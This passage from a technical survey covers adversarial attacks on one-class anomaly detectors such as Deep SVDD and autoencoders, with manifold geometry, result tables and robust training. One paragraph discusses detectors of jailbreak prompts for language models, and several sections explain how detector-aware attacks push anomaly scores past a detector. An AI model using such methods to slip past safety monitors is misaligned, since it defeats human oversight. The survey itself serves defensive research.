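They approximated the manifold of real images with an autoencoder and compared attacks that had to stay on it with attacks that had to leave it.

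| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the approximate manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of an adversarial change ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random change | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Distance needed on the manifold ÷ distance needed without restriction | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Distance needed off the manifold ÷ distance needed without restriction | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

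An attacker who avoids the manifold has to move hardly any farther than an unrestricted one, while an attacker who stays on it has to move four to six times as far. This supports the model less strongly than it appears to, because only on CIFAR-10 were adversarial changes more perpendicular to the manifold than the random changes in the third row. Also, if the classifier is roughly linear over such short distances, an attack confined to the manifold should need more distance by exactly the ratio in the second row, which is close to what Shamir and colleagues measured. An attack confined to the same number of random directions would have to move about as far. The results therefore show that most of the directions open to an attacker are off the manifold, but they are weak evidence that classifiers are unusually sensitive there.

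### Attacks on a known manifold

The clearest counterexample is *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Its data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The manifold is known exactly, since a point is on the inner sphere if and only if its length is 1.

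In "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer et al. trained a network with two hidden layers to distinguish points on two concentric spheres. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with PGD, rescaling the point to its original length after each step so that it stayed on its sphere. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error it found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

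A perfect one-class detector for the inner sphere could not detect this attack. It would score each point by how far its length is from 1, so every adversarial point would score exactly zero, as every normal point does. Every comparison between an adversarial point and a normal one would be a tie, giving an AUROC of 50. Gilmer and colleagues likewise conclude that this dataset offers no hope of finding a characteristic that shows adversarial inputs have been tampered with.

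They also prove that errors this rare can still be close to most points. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability μ. The errors are farthest from the other points on average when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a small cap has to reach almost that far. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives only 0.23.

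It is doubtful how far this carries over to photographs. The sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so nearly every direction runs along it. For images, estimates of intrinsic dimension suggest that most directions lead off the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues found no on-manifold errors on spheres in spaces of fewer than 100 dimensions, though their search may have missed some. They also constructed a hypothetical set of errors on MNIST that covered 1% of the digits and lay an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than the geometry required.

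Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were under-sampled, since even 50 million points are sparse on a 499-dimensional surface. On their own densely sampled circles, adversarial inputs appeared off the manifold even when the classifier made no errors on it. Gilmer and colleagues also found that a simpler network, which could represent the correct boundary exactly, learned it perfectly from 50 million points but not from one million. This fits the view of Stutz and colleagues that on-manifold attacks exploit generalisation errors, which a classifier trained on 5,000 photographs per class will also have.

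### Attacks on an approximate manifold

Nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, so on-manifold attacks on them need an approximation of it. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) used an image generator for this. They found the latent code from which the generator would produce a given image, then applied PGD to that code instead of the pixels. They report that such attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean more successful attacks.

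| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, pixel attack | Ordinary classifier, generator attack | Classifier trained on pixel attacks, pixel attack | Classifier trained on pixel attacks, generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.9% | 10.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.0% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Against ordinary classifiers, the generator attack did better than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10. Its large advantage was against classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks, which suggests that such training gives little protection against generator attacks. But the two attacks' budgets are not comparable, because the generator attack limits changes to the generator's input code, and a small change in the code can alter many pixels by a lot.

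Xiao and colleagues compared on-manifold and off-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10, giving both the same L2 budget. They treated the directions in which each class's images vary most as on-manifold, and the directions of least variation as off-manifold. An ordinary classifier was 12% accurate under attacks limited to the 500 directions of greatest variation, and 22% accurate under attacks limited to the 500 of least variation.

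This seems to contradict Shamir and colleagues because the two studies compare different things. Xiao and colleagues gave each attack the same number of directions and found that the classifier was more sensitive to those in which images vary a lot. Shamir and colleagues compared 128 on-manifold directions with all 2,944 others, which had a larger combined effect because there were so many more of them. The 500 directions are also a very rough approximation of a manifold of perhaps 26 dimensions, because a flat 500-dimensional space contains many images that look nothing like a photograph.

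A generator is also an imperfect substitute for the data manifold. It can produce unrealistic images, and it may be unable to produce some real ones. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their on-manifold letters were, strictly speaking, off the true manifold. Defences that rely on a generator have the same weakness. Defense-GAN cleans up adversarial images by replacing them with similar images from a generator. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recounts how an attack broke it by searching among the generator's own images.

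An attacker can also combine the two approaches. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) describes ordinary attacks as drifting off the manifold. It proposes suppressing the off-manifold part of the change while keeping to the same budget, mainly so that the attack also works on unfamiliar models.

### When the classifier's own region is too large

Recent work focuses less on the shape of the data and more on the shape of the set of inputs a classifier accepts as belonging to a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. To sample this set for cats, they start from random noise and adjust it until the network classifies it as a cat with that confidence.

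They measure the set's size with the *participation ratio*, which counts the directions in which a set of points varies substantially. If the variances in each direction are $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$, it equals

$$\frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_D^2}.$$

By this measure, three equal variances give a dimension of 3, while variances of 100, 1 and 1 give 1.04. Real CIFAR-10 images of one class had a dimension of about 10, while the set of inputs that an ordinary network classified as that class had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every image, so an image of a dog is almost always close to one the network would classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust to attack, as this account predicts.

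The account is less convincing about the actual distances. Salvatore and colleagues model the set as an ellipsoid and calculate the average squared distance to it from a random point. This average falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, four times the longest change that the usual budget of 8/255 allows. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), vulnerability increased with the number of input dimensions, but real data violated key assumptions of the existing geometric theories. High-dimensional geometry may therefore be only part of the explanation.

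For a detector, this account is compatible with the off-manifold account, because most of what the network classifies as a cat is noise that a description of real photographs would exclude. But one-class detectors can accept too much for the same reason. Deep SVDD, for example, has blind spots around any CIFAR-10 image, where a small change in any of thousands of independent directions leaves the anomaly score unchanged.

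### Off the manifold, but by how much

Even if every adversarial input were off the manifold, a detector would still have to detect the departure. Shamir and colleagues report how closely their autoencoders reproduced clean test images, which roughly indicates how precisely they had located the manifold.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average L2 length of a successful attack | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
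| Average L2 distance from a clean image to its reconstruction | 2.1 | 7.9 | 38.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder missed clean images by about 26 times the length of the attack. Suppose a detector used this reconstruction distance as its anomaly score, and the adversarial change was perpendicular both to the manifold and to the existing error. The score of a typical image would rise from 7.88 to

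$$\sqrt{7.88^2+0.30^2}\approx7.886,$$

an increase of less than 0.1%. Using the full budget of 8/255 would raise it to 8.07, or about 2%. Either increase would probably disappear among the ordinary differences between clean images. A better autoencoder would help, but it would need to be far better.

A detector that rejected everything slightly off the manifold would also reject many real photographs, because sensor noise moves them almost perpendicular to it. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 brightness steps out of 255 has an L2 length of 0.30 over 3,072 values, and JPEG compression often changes pixels by more than that. *DRIFT* (2026), a method for detecting AI-generated images, likewise distinguishes image transformations that mostly follow the manifold of real images from others that lead off it, with no attacker involved.

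An attack differs from noise of the same length in its effect on the classifier. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) points out that adversarial changes must be a tiny share of all possible changes, because otherwise adding random noise a few times would find one. Feinman and colleagues counted noisy images as normal when they tested their detector, so that it could not succeed merely by detecting noise.

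Like noise, gaps between training examples make a higher threshold necessary. In the earlier example of the circle with 12 training points, the higher threshold led the detector to accept a point well off the circle.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, describe a single manifold of natural images that contains both the training data and other datasets. A natural out-of-distribution input can therefore be on the manifold but far from the training data, as a photograph of a yield sign would be for a detector trained on stop signs.

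| Input to the stop-sign detector | Distance from real stop-sign photographs | Position relative to all natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Yield sign | Large | On the manifold |
| Stop sign with sensor noise | Small | Slightly off it |
| Stop sign with an adversarial change | At most ε | Usually slightly off it |
| Random pixels | Large | Far off it |

The distance between two random CIFAR-10 images is about 11 times the farthest an 8/255 attack can move an image. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* similarly defines an attack as a change smaller than half the smallest distance between classes. Under that definition, a detector could accept everything within half that distance of the normal data and still reject every unaltered image of another class, but it would also accept every altered stop sign. Good results on natural OOD inputs are therefore little evidence that a detector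 will catch adversarial ones.

All these distances are measured in pixel space, and the results may differ for a detector that works on a network's features. An attack succeeds by changing the classifier's output, so a change that is tiny in pixels must become large somewhere inside the network. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that match images with text, such as CLIP. The features of clean images vary mainly in a few directions, and attacks shifted features in directions where clean images vary little. The paper's proof that this increases the distance from clean data assumes that the shift is larger than the normal variation in those directions, and a detector needs the same condition to work.

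Adversarial inputs most plausibly produce abnormal features in a detector when it uses features of the model under attack. Deep SVDD has its own network, and an attack on a road-sign classifier may have little effect on it. An attacker who knows the detector can also look for a change that fools the classifier while keeping the detector's features close to normal.

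## How detectors perform on adversarial inputs

Whether a one-class detector catches an altered stop sign depends on how its own network responds to the alteration, which we can't predict from geometry alone. In detector-blind tests, the attacker alters inputs to fool some other model, and one-class detectors have scored anywhere from mediocre to very good. In detector-aware tests, the attacker alters inputs to manipulate the detector's anomaly score, and detectors without a defence usually perform far below chance.

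### Altered stop signs

When Ruff and colleagues introduced Deep SVDD in 2018, they included a small test on German stop signs, some of which had been adversarially altered without taking the detectors into account. They trained each detector on 780 ordinary photographs, each cropped to remove the border around the sign and resized to 32 × 32 pixels. The test set had 270 ordinary stop signs and 20 altered ones.

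Ruff and colleagues altered the stop signs with Boundary Attack, which needs only a classifier's final decisions and not its gradients. The attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original stop sign in small steps, keeping a step only if the classifier is still wrong. The difference from the original shrinks as the attack runs, so how visible it is depends on when the attacker stops. Their description of the test does not give the final size.

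| Detector | AUROC | Standard deviation over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| One-class Deep SVDD | 80.3 | 2.8 |
| Autoencoder | 79.1 | 3.0 |
| Soft-boundary Deep SVDD | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| Isolation forest | 73.8 | 0.9 |
| One-class SVM | 67.5 | 1.2 |
| Kernel density estimate | 60.5 | 1.7 |

Deep SVDD gave the altered sign a higher score than the ordinary one in about four out of five pairs. The ordinary signs with the highest scores were badly cropped or photographed from odd angles, so a threshold low enough to catch most of the altered signs would also reject some of these ordinary ones.

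With only 20 altered signs, the result depends heavily on which 20 they were. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper gives a formula for this sampling error. If $A$ is the AUROC as a fraction, $n_a$ the number of anomalies and $n_n$ the number of normal inputs, the standard error is the square root of

$$\frac{A(1-A)+(n_a-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_a\,n_n},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

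$Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random anomalies both outrank one random normal input, and $Q_2$ the probability that one anomaly outranks two normal inputs. For Deep SVDD, $A=0.803$, $Q_1=0.671$ and $Q_2=0.715$, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16+0.49+18.95}{20\times270}}\approx0.060,$$

or 6.0 points. A rough 95% interval runs from 68 to 92. Nearly all of the error comes from the small number of altered signs, so adding ordinary ones would hardly help. It would take about 230 altered signs to bring the standard error down to 2 points.

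The standard deviations in the table don't include this error, because they measure how the score varied between training runs with different random seeds. If each run had used 20 freshly drawn signs, every detector's standard deviation would have been around 6 or more, but the largest in the table is 4.9.

Deep SVDD's lead of 1.2 points over the autoencoder is therefore no evidence that it is better. Both detectors scored the same images, so their sampling errors partly cancel. But even if those errors had a correlation of 0.9, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. Deep SVDD's lead of nearly 20 points over the kernel density estimate is more than twice its standard error, even assuming no correlation. The test shows that some detectors can pick out altered signs better than chance, at least for this attack.

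### Altered speech

A much larger test comes from speaker verification, in which a system compares a recording with a sample of the claimed speaker's voice. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, altered recordings to make a verifier mistake one speaker for another, without trying to evade the detector. They played most of the altered recordings through loudspeakers and re-recorded them on phones, as an attacker might have to do in practice. The test set contained about 547,000 altered recordings.

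The basic detector takes features from wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network, and fits a sphere around genuine speech using essentially the soft-boundary Deep SVDD objective. Trained on audiobooks alone, it reached an AUROC of only 67. Its main problem was false alarms on genuine speech. It flagged 8.0% of new audiobook recordings but 65.7% of recordings from a second collection, taken from YouTube, that has background noise and sometimes several speakers.

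Wang and colleagues changed the detector by giving the features from each of several wav2vec layers their own sphere and pushing the centres apart, so that it would keep the different information in each layer. They also fitted a second sphere to genuine YouTube speech and trained the network to bring the two collections' centres and feature distributions together.

| Detector | AUROC | Audiobooks flagged | YouTube speech flagged | Altered speech missed |
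|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic one-class | 67 | 8.0% | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| With a sphere for each layer | 88 | 2.9% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| With the two collections aligned | 93 | 5.0% | 20.9% | 14.0% |
| With both changes | 95 | 2.6% | 19.9% | 11.2% |
| Resynthesis | 90 | 5.2% | 17.3% | 30.0% |

Unlike a one-class classifier, the resynthesis method regenerates each recording with a speech synthesiser, which tends to remove an attacker's changes, and raises an alarm if the verifier's score changes a lot. It missed more attacks because it measures the change in only one verifier's score, and many of the attacks had targeted other verifiers.

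The extra YouTube data accounts for only part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues added those recordings to the basic detector's training set, its AUROC rose from 67 to 77, compared with 93 with alignment.

The detectors could have scored well by detecting the sound of the playback and recording equipment instead of the adversarial changes. About 93% of the altered recordings in the full dataset had passed through a loudspeaker and a phone, and Wang and colleagues do not describe doing the same with the genuine speech. The false alarms on YouTube speech show that recording conditions strongly affected the detectors' scores. Playing genuine speech through the same loudspeakers would have distinguished between the two explanations.

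Wang and colleagues trained the detectors only on genuine speech, but used known attacks to choose which version to keep. They chose the one with the lowest equal error rate on validation data. This is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common, so calculating it requires altered recordings.

### Altered images and unfamiliar objects

The stop-sign and speech tests include no natural anomalies for comparison. In *CADet*, Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) tested natural anomalies and adversarial inputs with the same features. They used contrastive learning to train a network on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, with no anomalies, so that two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of one photograph got similar features and different photographs got different ones.

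The first test used the maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far the features of each small group of images differed from those of normal photographs. The natural anomalies came from ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar objects that classifiers tend to mislabel with confidence, and from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The adversarial inputs were ImageNet photographs altered with PGD. The last column shows results for the PGD test repeated with features from an ordinary classifier trained on labels.

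| Images per group | ImageNet-O | iNaturalist | PGD | PGD, classifier's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.3 | 95.4 | 70.5 | 57.4 |
| 5 | 73.2 | 99.2 | 84.0 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 88.0 | 99.5 | 96.6 | 70.5 |
| 20 | 97.7 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 85.8 |

Altered photographs were easier to detect than the unfamiliar objects in ImageNet-O when the detector used contrastive features, but much harder when it used the classifier's features. Yet the classifier's features did almost as well as the contrastive ones on ImageNet-O (85.5 for groups of ten) and equally well on iNaturalist. A detector's performance on unfamiliar objects is therefore a poor guide to its performance on attacks.

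The iNaturalist scores overstate performance because that test used only plants, which resemble one another, and the measure responds to similarity within a group. Testing on groups is also unrealistic, since an attacker might send just one altered image. CADet instead scores single images. It makes several randomly transformed copies of an image, then adds the copies' average similarity to one another and, with a chosen weight, their average similarity to normal photographs. It flags an image with a low total as anomalous. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report that CADet beat earlier detectors of adversarial images on ImageNet and roughly matched methods for detecting unfamiliar classes.

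CSI detects unfamiliar classes well but is unreliable on adversarial inputs because it scales its score by the length of an image's feature vector. That vector tends to be shorter for unfamiliar objects, but adversarial changes typically make it longer, so an altered image can look more normal than the original by this measure.

### When normal data are not enough

Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, tried to use the manifold assumption more directly. They compressed the internal activations of the classifier under attack to two or three dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then estimated the density of each class in the compressed space from unaltered images and treated low density as a sign of attack.

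Detection failed when the compression map was trained on unaltered digits alone, because the map placed adversarial digits among the ordinary ones. It worked only after adversarial digits were added to the training data. Training on normal data alone doesn't ensure that the map preserves the directions in which an attack moves an input.

The final detector combined the densities from several layers. Under three attacks aimed at the classifier, the protected system averaged above 80% accuracy on MNIST and above 70% on CIFAR-10, counting a rejected attack as correct. Without the detector, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to zero. But the system was no longer a one-class detector, since it had trained on attacks.

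Recent detectors of adversarial *prompts* for language models raise the same question about what counts as normal data. A jailbreak prompt is written or optimised to make a model answer a request it should refuse. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compresses a model's internal activations and finds that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts become separable in early layers. But its classifier trains on labelled examples of both, so it is a two-class detector. The test used 100 jailbreaks and 100 ordinary prompts and left out optimiser-generated attacks, which are the closest equivalent of PGD.

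*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) is closer to the one-class idea. It computes a score from how entropy changes within a model's intermediate layers and needs no further training. But choosing an entropy pattern still requires checking which ones separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which can't be done with normal prompts alone.

### Attacking the anomaly score

All of these results assume that the attacker ignores the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors by designing attacks with the detectors in mind.

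For one-class detectors, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, set out a general attack. The attacker uses PGD to push up

$$J(x)=y\,s(x),\qquad y=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if } x \text{ is normal,}\\-1&\text{if } x \text{ is an anomaly,}\end{cases}$$

where $s(x)$ is the anomaly score. The attack raises the scores of normal inputs and lowers those of anomalies. For an autoencoder, $s(x)$ is the distance between the input and its reconstruction. That means the *altered* input, because the detector never receives the original. When Lo and colleagues measured the distance from the original instead, the attack was weaker.

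Some earlier studies had altered only the normal inputs or only the anomalies, which can make a detector look far more robust than it is. In the earlier example with six pairs of stop signs and anomalies, an attacker who raised every stop sign's score by 0.2 and lowered every anomaly's score by 0.2 cut the AUROC from 83.3 to 41.7, which is below chance. Either change alone, with the same budget per image, would have left the AUROC at 66.7 and suggested that the detector still works.

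Lo and colleagues measured the difference on an undefended autoencoder, with perturbations limited to 25/255 for MNIST, 16/255 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Inputs altered | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 89.2 | 55.0 |
| Anomalies only | 93.9 | 78.8 | 33.2 |
| Normal inputs only | 16.7 | 28.4 | 11.1 |
| Both | 5.1 | 8.8 | 3.4 |

On MNIST, altering only the anomalies lowered an undefended autoencoder's score by just 2.5 points. Altering the normal digits as well brought the score down to 5.1, so the detector ranked nearly every altered anomaly as more normal than nearly every altered normal digit.

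An autoencoder scores an input by its reconstruction error, so small changes can raise a normal digit's score much more easily than they can lower an anomaly's. To raise a normal digit's score, the attacker only has to add a pattern that the decoder can't reproduce. A change of 25/255 to all 1,024 values of a 32 × 32 digit has an L2 length of about 3.1, and any part of it missing from the reconstruction adds to the score. To lower an anomaly's score, the attacker has to make a network trained on 8s reconstruct a 3 accurately.

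One-sided tests still make sense for a specific threat. Someone who wants a billboard accepted as a stop sign needs to alter only the billboard, and someone who wants to trigger false alarms needs to alter only real stop signs. The two-sided AUROC measures performance in a worse situation, where attackers have altered every input. It suits a general claim of robustness, but it can overstate the danger to a system that faces only one kind of attacker.

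The attack also has to target the detector's final score. When Lo and colleagues attacked the encoder's internal features instead, the MNIST result fell only to 77.3. A single large gradient step on the score, instead of repeated small ones, lowered it to 35.0. An attack confined to the outermost ring of pixels, about 12% of the image, cut it to 1.4 when each pixel in the ring could change by up to 160/255. This kind of attack is easier to carry out physically, for example by putting a printed frame around an object.

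Other designs did little better. Lo and colleagues tested seven kinds of autoencoder-based detector, some with extra networks trained to sharpen the reconstructions. Under the two-sided attack, the detectors scored from 5.1 to 29.5 on MNIST and from 2.7 to 14.1 on CIFAR-10.

An attacker does not need access to the detector. Lo and colleagues also made altered images against a substitute detector trained for the same task, then gave them to the autoencoder. Its AUROC fell from 96.4 to 79.0 on MNIST and from 55.0 to 22.7 on CIFAR-10. Keeping a detector's weights secret therefore gives some protection, but not much on photographs.

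### Deep SVDD under attack

In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) applied the same two-sided attack to Deep SVDD. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps from ten random starting points, limiting the perturbation to 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. They also used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, and a black-box attack that uses the detector's scores but not its gradients.

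| Data | No attack | Black-box | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.8 | 65.7 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5 | 66.8 | 48.7 | 38.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 54.6 | 22.4 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.0 | 55.3 | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 60.3 | 42.7 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| MVTec-AD (manufacturing defects) | 67.0 | 36.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Brain MRI scans | 74.5 | 52.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

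PGD reversed the ranking on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST, where it left Deep SVDD at about chance. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered the score to 9.7, so even 1,000 steps of PGD from ten starting points had missed many of the most damaging changes. Both the PGD and AutoAttack figures are upper limits on how well Deep SVDD withstands attacks within these budgets, since a better attack might lower them further.

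Detectors that do far better than Deep SVDD on unaltered photographs had no advantage under attack. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the CLIP model that Liznerski and colleagues fine-tuned with outliers fell from 99.6 to 0.3, and that of CSI fell from 94.3 to 2.7. Deep SVDD scored higher under attack, at 22.4, but it still ranked inputs in the wrong order about three times out of four, which makes it no more useful than the others, and much of the difference disappears under AutoAttack.

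Training on anomalies doesn't by itself make a detector robust to attack. Mirzaei and colleagues' method generates images close to the normal data and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. When they didn't attack the classifier during training, it scored 93.1 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0.0 under PGD. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and two sets of medical scans, it scored between 89.2 and 98.4 without an attack and 0.0 with one.

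### Why small changes are enough

The Deep SVDD loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training examples, so it doesn't directly limit how quickly the outputs change as an input moves away from an example.

For example, suppose a linear detector with one output has 3,000 input values that are 0 in every normal image. Each has a weight of 0.02 or −0.02, left over from random initialization. These weights don't affect the distance loss, because they are always multiplied by 0. Weight decay would shrink them, but it was extremely weak in Ruff and colleagues' experiments.

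Suppose also that training has brought every normal output to within 0.1 of the centre. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise each value that has a positive weight and lower each one that has a negative weight, so that all the effects add up. The output then moves by

$$3000\times0.02\times\frac{8}{255}\approx1.88.$$

An altered normal image therefore ends up at least 1.78 from the centre. The attacker can apply the reverse changes to an anomaly that started 1.5 from the centre and move it exactly onto the centre, using only part of the budget. Every such anomaly scored higher than every normal image before the attack and scores lower after it, so the AUROC falls from 100 to 0.

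If each of the 3,000 values instead moved up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the output would typically move by only about 0.03. A detector can therefore pass a test with noisy images and still fail completely against an attack. For the same reason, the sensor noise in real training photographs does little to reduce these weights during training.

A real network isn't linear, but over short distances it behaves similarly. Let $J(x)$ be the network's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of each input value on each output. The gradient of the anomaly score is

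$$\nabla s(x)=2\,J(x)^\top\big(\varphi(x)-c\big).$$

For a normal input that maps exactly to the centre, the gradient of the score is zero, but a small change δ can still raise the score. The new score is approximately $\|J(x)\,\delta\|^2$, which can be large if $J(x)$ is large in some direction. We can infer from a low training loss that $\varphi(x)$ is close to $c$ at the training examples, but very little about $J(x)$. The zero gradient is one reason to start PGD from a random point near the input, where the gradient is no longer zero.

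To make an anomaly look perfectly normal, the attacker needs a change $\delta$ that satisfies $J(x)\,\delta=c-\varphi(x)$. For the CIFAR-10 network, this gives 128 equations with 3,072 unknowns, so there are usually infinitely many solutions. The attack succeeds if one of them fits within the budget, and Deep SVDD's loss does nothing to prevent that. The loss constrains the network even less around anomalies than around normal inputs, because training includes no anomalies.

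Adding anomalies to the training set constrains the outputs at more points, but the outputs can still change just as quickly between those points. This is consistent with the drop from 93.1 to 0.0 in Mirzaei and colleagues' ordinarily trained classifier, and with Anders and colleagues' theorem about gradients perpendicular to the manifold.

### Natural, detector-blind and detector-aware tests compared

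Deep SVDD and autoencoders both have published scores for natural anomalies, detector-blind attacks and detector-aware attacks.

| Detector | Natural anomalies | Detector-blind attack | Detector-aware attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 94.8 on MNIST, 64.8 on CIFAR-10 | 80.3 on stop signs | 10.8 on MNIST, 22.4 on CIFAR-10 |
| Autoencoder | 96.4 on MNIST, 55.0 on CIFAR-10 | 79.1 on stop signs | 5.1 on MNIST, 3.4 on CIFAR-10 |

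The large drop from natural anomalies to detector-aware attacks is well supported, because within each row those two columns use the same datasets and the same division into normal and anomalous classes, and the only intended difference is the attack. Mirzaei and colleagues' Deep SVDD scores without an attack match Ruff and colleagues' 2018 averages to the decimal on both datasets, so they may have copied those averages instead of measuring the scores on the networks they attacked. Even if they did, the drop is far too large for that to explain it.

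The rows are harder to compare with each other. Lo and colleagues allowed changes of 25/255 on MNIST, about three times Mirzaei and colleagues' 8/255, so the autoencoder's lower score there doesn't show that it is more fragile. On CIFAR-10, both groups allowed changes of the same size, but their networks and PGD settings differed.

The detector-blind and detector-aware columns measure different things. In the detector-blind stop-sign test, the anomalies are altered stop signs and the normal inputs are unaltered ones, so the AUROC measures how well a detector recognises tampering. In the detector-aware tests, the anomalies are other classes and the attacker has altered both groups, so the AUROC measures how well the detector still ranks anomalies above normal inputs after tampering. Deep SVDD's scores of 80.3 and 22.4 therefore should not be read as a drop in performance. A detector that gives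 every altered image a high anomaly score could in principle do well on the first test and badly on the second, because altered normal images would also score high.

Differences between the datasets also make the results harder to compare. Stop signs look much more alike than the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, which should make small changes easier to detect. A fair comparison would train one detector on stop signs and test it on unaltered yield signs, stop signs altered to fool a classifier, and stop and yield signs altered to fool the detector, with the same perturbation budget for all altered signs.

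The table also omits an attack that matters for the stop-sign camera: altering a stop sign so that the road-sign classifier misreads it but the detector still accepts it. The attacker could use PGD to increase the classifier's error minus a multiple of the anomaly score. This is probably easier than disguising a yield sign, because a stop sign already has a low score that the attacker only has to maintain. Ruff and colleagues' stop-sign network maps images of 3,072 values to 32 outputs. For small changes, keeping all 32 outputs fixed rules out at most 32 independent directions, which leaves the attacker at least 3,040 in which to fool the classifier.

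## Robust training and certified bounds

Deep SVDD's loss doesn't limit how fast the network's output changes around a training example, so small changes to an input can greatly change its score. Adversarial training is meant to fix this by training the network on inputs altered to fool it. A Lipschitz network has layers that limit how fast its output can change, which gives a lower bound on the detector's AUROC under any attack up to a given size.

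### Why adversarial training needs anomalies

To train a classifier adversarially, developers alter each training example so that its loss rises as far as the budget allows, and then train on the altered version:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

A classifier's training set contains every class, so the network trains on altered cats labelled "cat" and altered dogs labelled "dog". A one-class detector trains only on normal examples. If stop signs are the normal class, it can learn to keep the score of an altered stop sign low. The score of an altered billboard should stay high, but the detector has no such examples to train on.

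Training on altered normal examples alone also rewards the wrong behaviour. For one-class Deep SVDD, the robust version of the loss is

$$\min_W\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\|\varphi(x_i+\delta;W)-c\|^2.$$

A collapsed network, which maps every input to the center, still has zero loss under robust training because changing the input doesn't change its output. Even if the network doesn't collapse, the easiest way to keep its output stable under small changes to stop signs may be to keep it stable under most changes to any image, including those that distinguish a billboard from a stop sign.

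Lo and colleagues tried this kind of training on an autoencoder. It raised the AUROC under a PGD attack on both normal inputs and anomalies from 5.1 to 35.7 on MNIST and from 3.4 to 14.5 on CIFAR-10, but the autoencoder still ranked most pairs of a normal input and an anomaly in the wrong order. They also tested four other defences designed for classifiers, the best of which reached 50.4 on MNIST and 14.7 on CIFAR-10.

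### PrincipaLS: leaving the attacker less room

A one-class detector only has to describe normal data, so it can discard information that a classifier would need to tell its classes apart. Lo and colleagues use this in PrincipaLS (principal latent space), which discards nearly everything an autoencoder's encoder produces.

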